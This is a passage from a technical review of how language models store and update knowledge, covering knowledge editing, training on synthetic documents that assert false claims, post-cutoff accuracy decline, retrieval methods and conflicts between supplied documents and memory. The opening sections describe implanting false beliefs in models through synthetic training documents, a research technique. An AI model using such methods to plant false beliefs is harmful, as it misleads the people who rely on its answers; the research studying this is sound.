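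Prior knowledge limits what a model accepts. Models usually began to accept a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped when the claim was egregious. For an egregious claim about programmers' comments, the acceptance rate fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the model trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of on 40,000 different ones. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question before this training explained about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures.

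If a language model has a connected picture of physics, replacing the inverse square law with an inverse cube law would be hard because so much else would have to change. But it could also be hard because the inverse square law appears in so many documents. Experimenters could separate these explanations by comparing an often-repeated fact on which little else depends, such as a celebrity's middle name, with a rarely stated fact that many others imply. If connections matter, the rarely stated fact should be harder to replace than its frequency suggests.

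A model can also learn a new version of a fact without losing the old one. The model trained on the false gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The effect of training depended on the task, as did the effect of edits to the current year, which changed either the year a model gives or the tense it predicts, but rarely both.

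### Whether failed edits reveal anything about knowledge

A failed edit may show only that the editing tool is crude, and ROME's equations support this objection. The edit responds to a key that the model computes at the end of the name "Corvane". A question about Birch's job never mentions Corvane, so it doesn't produce that key. A question about the company that makes the C4 pump doesn't produce it either, unless the model computes something very similar while answering. These failures would therefore be likely even if the model's knowledge were well connected.

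Slocum and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. AlphaEdit failed in a 70-billion-parameter model, but synthetic documents produced coherent sets of answers in the same model, so AlphaEdit's failure can't mean that the model is unable to hold a coherent alternative. AlphaEdit was also at a disadvantage because its format suits short subjects and objects, and the claims were long narratives.

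Failed edits are still useful evidence despite this objection. If an edit changes who runs Corvane but leaves Birch's job unchanged, the answer about Birch doesn't depend on the part of the network that the edit altered. The model may have learned the two directions from different sentences and stored them separately. That fits the success of stating a new fact in the prompt, since a model could still combine separately stored facts when it processes a question.

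A model trained on synthetic documents may also get a fact's consequences right without connecting the fact to its other knowledge, because the documents may state those consequences. A better test would leave them out of the documents. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines, for example, whether training a model on the discovery of a new planet in 2025 also makes it more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. If none of the training documents mentioned textbooks, a change in that answer would have to come from what the model already knew about planets and textbooks.

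## How deployed systems catch up with a changed world

A knowledge edit replaces one fact at a time, but an election, a merger or a new software release changes many facts at once. Developers can also update a deployed system by adding new information to the prompt, having the system retrieve documents when a question arrives (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), continuing to train the model on newer text, or replacing the model. The faster a system's answers get worse after its training data end, the more urgently it needs one of these updates.

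### How far accuracy falls after the cutoff

In 2021 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues showed that language models perform worse on text written after their training period, and that their performance keeps falling as the text gets newer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, describes a later finding that newer models, though more capable, often decline faster on questions about the time after their release.

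*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline in current models with 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each question is about a financial fact that first became public in that month, such as the day in August 2024 on which the S&P 500 closed lowest. Each has four options, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent right. The next table compares the first and last four months of a period of about a year, which for most models ends with the month of release. Four older Qwen2.5 models, released before any of the months compared, answered the same questions.

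| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in the older models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.1 | 3.9 |

The older models could only guess throughout, so their small decline suggests the later questions were slightly harder. Most of the remaining decline comes from missing knowledge. A small decline doesn't mean a model handles the passage of time better. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, averaged only about 31 per cent, so its score had little room to fall. The same effect may partly explain why more capable models seem to decline faster.

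Accuracy on these questions falls steeply because nobody could have known the answers earlier. Where new facts replace old ones, the decline can be more gradual. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on medical guidelines and found that accuracy fell roughly linearly with the year of the current guideline, without a sharp drop at the training cutoff. Models already did worse on recent guidelines from before the cutoff than on older ones, as expected if little text about the recent ones existed when training ended.

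Accuracy may not decline on questions that need no new facts. In *Test of Time* (2025), reasoning models' accuracy on synthesised mathematics and physics questions stayed stable over 26 months spanning their cutoffs. Accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found that Grok 4.7 scored 56.5 per cent on puzzles posted in 2020 or earlier and 32.0 per cent on the most recent ones, although its stated cutoff covers both groups. The recent puzzles may be harder, which is why the comparison with older models in *FinCutBench* matters.

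### Forecasts and software libraries

Evidence is mixed on whether more recent knowledge improves forecasting. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it should help with questions that depend on recent trends. But *FOReCAst* (2025) found no systematic decline as events moved further from a model's cutoff. Its example is GPT-2, whose data end in 2017. If such an old model forecasts badly at every distance, its accuracy has little room to fall, so this result may not carry over to stronger models.

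Li and colleagues tested models' memory and forecasting on the same company results. In the memory test, a model had to give a company's earnings per share for a quarter from the name and date alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was right for 87 per cent of results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31 per cent of those published after the decline was complete. In the forecasting test, the prompt also supplied the company's latest four published quarters and its official guidance, all from before the quarter began. Forecast errors roughly doubled between the two periods, but they rose about as much in Qwen2.5-72B, which is too old to have memorised results from either period, so losing the memory of the outcome made no measurable difference when the prompt supplied recent figures.

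Four models also sorted 30 assets into groups by expected return. For the American market, their advantage over Qwen2.5-72B in rank correlation shrank by an average of 0.33. The change for the Chinese market was small and not significant. The models may have become worse at forecasting the American market, or remembered share prices may have raised their earlier scores.

When a software library changes, a model may write code that calls functions that no longer exist. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict a library's official documentation, an early stage of this problem. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on web pages from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time, and compared each month's version with a reference model trained on pages from the whole period.

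For PyTorch, a machine-learning library from 2016, a model's perplexity was about 19 per cent higher than the reference model's on releases later than its data, but no higher on releases from around the same time as its data. For NumPy, a numerical library from 1995, it was about 7 per cent higher in both cases, so the time gap hardly mattered. These results fit the idea that models become outdated faster on libraries that change faster. They don't show how much of the generated code would fail. A new page layout also raises perplexity, and a single renamed function can break a program while barely affecting the average.

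### Retrieval when facts keep changing

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared retrieval with changes to the weights. Their benchmark contains 513 dated statements about events between January 2024 and October 2025, such as who became the world's richest person on which day. From these they built three groups of questions:

- 513 questions about one date, such as who was the richest person on 20 August 2025;
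- 218 questions about several dates, such as everyone who was the richest person at some point in 2024;
- 59 questions that combine several subjects, such as which company's rising share price cost Elon Musk the position on 10 September 2025.

They added 111 questions about events before 2024 and 817 from TruthfulQA to check whether an update harms a model's existing abilities. All three models they tested had cutoffs in 2023.

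Plain RAG retrieves four statements and answers from them. ReAct, an older method, lets the model decide whether to search again, here for up to three steps. WISE is an editing method like ROME, but keeps its edits in a separate memory. LoRA fine-tuning trains small matrices added to the original weights. Scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Model and method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects | TruthfulQA |
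|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 46.5 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Plain RAG | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| ReAct | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 | 48.0 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o, no update | 61.3 | 14.8 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 67.3 |
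| Plain RAG | 9.9 | 86.7 | 50.5 | 25.4 | 64.9 |
| ReAct | 7.2 | 93.4 | 56.4 | 45.8 | 69.9 |
| Chronos | 64.0 | 96.3 | 66.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

Llama learned most of the individual facts through LoRA, but it could rarely list the people who had held a position in a given year, and its score on older events fell by about a quarter. With WISE, later edits overwrote earlier ones, so the edited model named Elon Musk as the richest person on five different dates, although three different people had been the richest on those dates.

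The low scores of plain RAG and ReAct on older events are weak evidence about retrieval itself, because the prompts restricted the model to the retrieved statements, none of which dates from before 2024. The model was not supposed to supply even correct answers from memory.

Chronos, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, works in four steps:

1. The model extracts the people and things in the question and the period it asks about.
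2. A search ranks the statements by similarity to the question and by date.
3. The model adds older facts from memory and looks for missing evidence.
4. It answers from a timeline of all the events and a separate timeline for each person or thing.

The ranking in the second step uses

score = α · similarity + (1 − α) · exp(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the number of days between a statement's date and the period in question, α is 0.75 and τ is 180 days. This rule has a weakness. Musk regained the top position on 8 June 2024 and still held it on 20 August 2025, 438 days later. Larry Ellison took it on 10 September 2025, only 21 days after the date in the question. The date term is 0.09 for the statement about Musk and 0.89 for the one about Ellison, so if the two are equally similar to the question, the wrong one ranks higher. Chronos can still answer correctly because it retrieves several statements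 and puts them in order.

Tests that removed one part of Chronos at a time support this reading. Removing the date from the ranking lowered GPT-4o's score on one-date questions by 4.3 points, and removing the separate timelines lowered it by 6.4. Removing the step that recalls older facts cut the score on events before 2024 from 64.0 to 6.3. Much of Chronos's advantage on these questions therefore comes from letting the model use its memory.

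The advantage on questions about several subjects is more interesting, but it rests on only 59 questions, of which GPT-4o answered 42 correctly with Chronos and 27 with ReAct. The search was also easier than a web search because it covered only the short, correctly dated statements that the questions were based on, while the web has many undated and outdated pages.

### One reform and thousands of changed facts

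On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and urban wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) is a benchmark of 7,995 questions based on the reform. One asks which province the commune of Hòa Hiệp, in the old province of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, belongs to. The right answer is now Ho Chi Minh City. Where the answer changed, the benchmark usually stores the old one too, so it can distinguish outdated answers from other errors. Places the reform did not change serve as controls.

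Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models for knowledge of the reform. A model passed if it named the new province for at least half of the affected communes when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models passed, but only one of the 26 open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves did, more than a year after the change.

Mentioning the reform in a question can make a model look better informed than it is. Three models that failed the test went from no correct answers to between 19 and 43 per cent when the question mentioned a reorganisation, but scored at most 8 per cent when the question gave only a date. They were probably guessing a likely neighbour.

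Of the 20 models that knew about the reform, 14 named only the new province for at most 11 per cent of communes when the question gave no hint. Most models gave the new answer when the question included a date after the reform, much as smaller models do with office-holders. The position of the date made a large difference. The next table covers 80 communes for which the question doesn't name the old province.

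| Where the model gets the date | Answers that name only the old province |
|---|---|
| No date | 78–100% |
| System prompt, without reasoning | 68–100% in 10 of 12 models |
| Earlier message or result of a date tool, without reasoning | 69–99% |
| "As of" and the date in the question, without reasoning | 10–86%, except 1% in Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| "As of" and the date in the question, with reasoning | None in seven of eight models |

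Phan and Nguyen planned these comparisons after seeing their main results and ran each only once, so the exact figures may vary. But the gap between the second row and the last is too large to dismiss. A date in the system prompt gives a model the current day, but putting the date in the question also makes clear which period the answer should cover. Offering a tool that returns the date helped little. Without reasoning, five of six models never called it, and the sixth, GPT-6 Luna, called it for 29 per cent of questions but gave the old province every time.

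A date can also make models less accurate on unchanged places. It led Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to assign some of these places to a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on one set by about 20 points.

GPT-6's results show that a model can reflect an event in some answers but not in related ones. When asked which province the area of a merged province now belongs to, it named the right successor for all 29 merged provinces that had taken a different name. But when asked about a commune inside one of them, it seldom gave the new province, although this follows from its answer about the merged province. The question about a province may itself hint at a merger, since people don't normally ask which province a province is in.

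No one can deduce the new names of individual communes from the merger of provinces. When the question mentioned the reform, GPT-6 gave 40 per cent of the names correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 65 per cent. Four other models gave the correct new province for most communes but at most 4 per cent of the new names. The wrong answers are more likely due to facts the models lacked than to facts they failed to apply.

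Some outdated answers may also reflect a reasonable reading of the question. Someone who gives an address with an abolished district may want the province it used to be in. When the question used a commune's new name, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of names that had also existed before the reform, so this explanation doesn't account for every model's outdated answers.

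### When a document and the model's memory disagree

A supplied document can contradict what a model learned in training. According to the studies that Phan and Nguyen review, whether the model follows the document or its training depends on what else is in the prompt. In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that question-answering models often gave a memorised answer even after the researchers changed the name in the document. In 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues found that large language models accept a coherent document that contradicts what they learned, but often give the memorised answer when the prompt contains evidence for both answers.

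An outdated document in the prompt can cancel the effect of a current one. Suppose a model's training makes Alder 20 times as likely as Birch to hold an office. The prompt includes a document naming Birch, which is 50 times as likely to exist if Birch holds the office as if Alder does. This changes the odds to 2.5 to 1 in Birch's favour. If the prompt also includes an old document naming Alder, and the model gives it the same weight, the odds return to 20 to 1 for Alder. A model that took account of the dates would ignore the old document, because that document would name Alder whether or not Birch had since taken over. Even without using the dates, a model could answer correctly if it had already learned about Birch in training, because it would start with odds in Birch's favour.

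The retrieval tests in *ViAdminShift* fit this pattern. When the prompt included a passage written after the reform, seven small models that hadn't learned about the reform in training answered 71 to 98 per cent of questions correctly, but 2 to 19 per cent of their answers were outdated. Adding a passage from before the reform raised the share of outdated answers to between 14 and 30 per cent, and stating each passage's date lowered it by at most 4 percentage points. With the same pairs of passages, at most 5 per cent of answers were outdated for five models that had learned about the reform in training.

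The results also depended on whether the two passages were of the same type. In these tests, both passages came from Wikipedia or both came from a template. When the new passage was a Wikipedia excerpt and the old one a short template that stated the old answer directly, the small models gave outdated answers in 32 to 62 per cent of cases, compared with 1 to 16 per cent for the better-informed models. The better-informed models were also mostly larger or from other companies, so prior knowledge may not fully explain their advantage.

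A model can copy an outdated answer from the question as well as recall it from memory. Given a new passage, Qwen3.5-2B returned the old address for 74 per cent of addresses in normal spelling. When Phan and Nguyen removed the accents and other marks from the same addresses, its accuracy rose from 5 to 49 per cent. Its memory and the content of the passage hadn't changed, so the spelling of the question must have affected how much it copied.

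Systems that run their own searches face the same conflict, and they must also choose their own documents. Phan and Nguyen describe RT-QA, a 2026 benchmark of Chinese-language questions about live websites. Search agents that had the current time in their system prompt still shifted to past dates they found on retrieved pages. Even when a search finds the right page, the model may discount it, as when Gemini 3 treated real reports from 2026 as fiction.

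### Continued training on dated text

Continued training avoids a conflict in the prompt, but it can overwrite older knowledge (called forgetting). Li and colleagues studied this in *TiC-LM* with 114 monthly collections from Common Crawl. They first trained a model on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then continued training it on each later month. They split the remaining token budget equally among those months, which came to about 2.9 billion tokens per month in the longer runs.

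To limit forgetting, they mixed in text from earlier months, which is called replay. If B is the budget for month t and α is the share for new text, the new month gets αB tokens and each earlier month gets

(1 − α)B / (t − 1)

In month 101, setting α to one half gives half the budget to new text and 0.5 per cent to each of the 100 earlier months. Setting α to 1/t gives every month, including the new one, an equal share of about 1 per cent.

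The next table gives each method's log-perplexity minus that of the reference model trained on the whole period, so lower is better. All columns except the first use test material from about the same time as the latest training data. The last row shows results for a series of models trained from scratch about every two years.

| Method | Older web pages | Current web pages | Stack Overflow | PyTorch | NumPy | Mathematics answers |
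|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.045 | −0.002 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| Half new text | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.032 | 0.038 | −0.008 |
| All months alike | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.038 | −0.025 |
| New model every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.008 | −0.028 |

Replay almost eliminated the forgetting of older web pages. It also improved results on mathematics and NumPy, where much of the useful text is in older crawls, but worsened them on PyTorch and the programming site Stack Overflow, where recent text matters more. Since no single mixture suits every subject, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* suggests choosing the mixture by testing each candidate on text newer than its training data, which would favour recent text only where it helps.

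The continued model, trained on text that was half new and with a learning rate that shrank from month to month, roughly matched the series of new models on general web pages while using 2.6 times less computation. It scored slightly lower on a set of general ability tests, at 49.3 compared with 50.6 for the series.

A model trained on new web crawls every month may not learn a month's facts until later. In tests on names in Wikipedia articles, performance for a given month often peaked only after training on crawls from years later. This delay is consistent with text about an event accumulating over time, and a model can therefore learn the style of recent web pages before it learns what has happened.

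Li and colleagues measured only perplexity on dated material because they found accuracy scores too noisy at this scale of training. The results therefore don't show whether a continued model would name Birch when asked who holds the office. The LoRA result for Llama gives reason for doubt, since that model learned individual facts but couldn't combine them. But the two methods differ a great deal. LoRA trained on a few hundred short statements, while *TiC-LM* used billions of tokens of ordinary text, which states many of a change's consequences.

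### A new model, and how the routes compare

A new model can learn about a change from what people have written about it, but may still give the old answer by default. Phan and Nguyen tested 13 releases of Claude, and all but the four oldest knew about the Vietnamese reform. When the question had no date, seven of the nine later models gave the new province alone for at most 10 per cent of communes. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did so about half the time. Decades of text used the old map, which may be why learning about the reform didn't immediately change the default.

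| Route | Delay | How far the change spreads | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None, once someone has written the text | Only to answers that use the prompt, and a date in the system prompt often has little effect | Answers about things that did not change |
| Retrieval | Until a page is online and the search can find it | To questions for which the search finds the right pages, less reliably if the answer combines several | Correct answers, when old pages appear beside new ones |
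| Continued training | About a month in *TiC-LM*, but years for some facts | Far in principle, but narrow after fine-tuning on short statements | Older knowledge without replay, and fast-changing subjects with too much of it |
| New model | Months between the end of the data and release | To most related answers if the text covers them, though old defaults can persist | Little through forgetting, but at the highest cost |

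Retrieval is the obvious choice for a fact that changed last week, since no training run could include it in time. Newer weights still help, because the models that already knew the Vietnamese reform were much less easily misled by outdated passages. A fairer test of that benefit would give the same mixed passages to two versions of one model, only one of which had continued training on text from after the reform.
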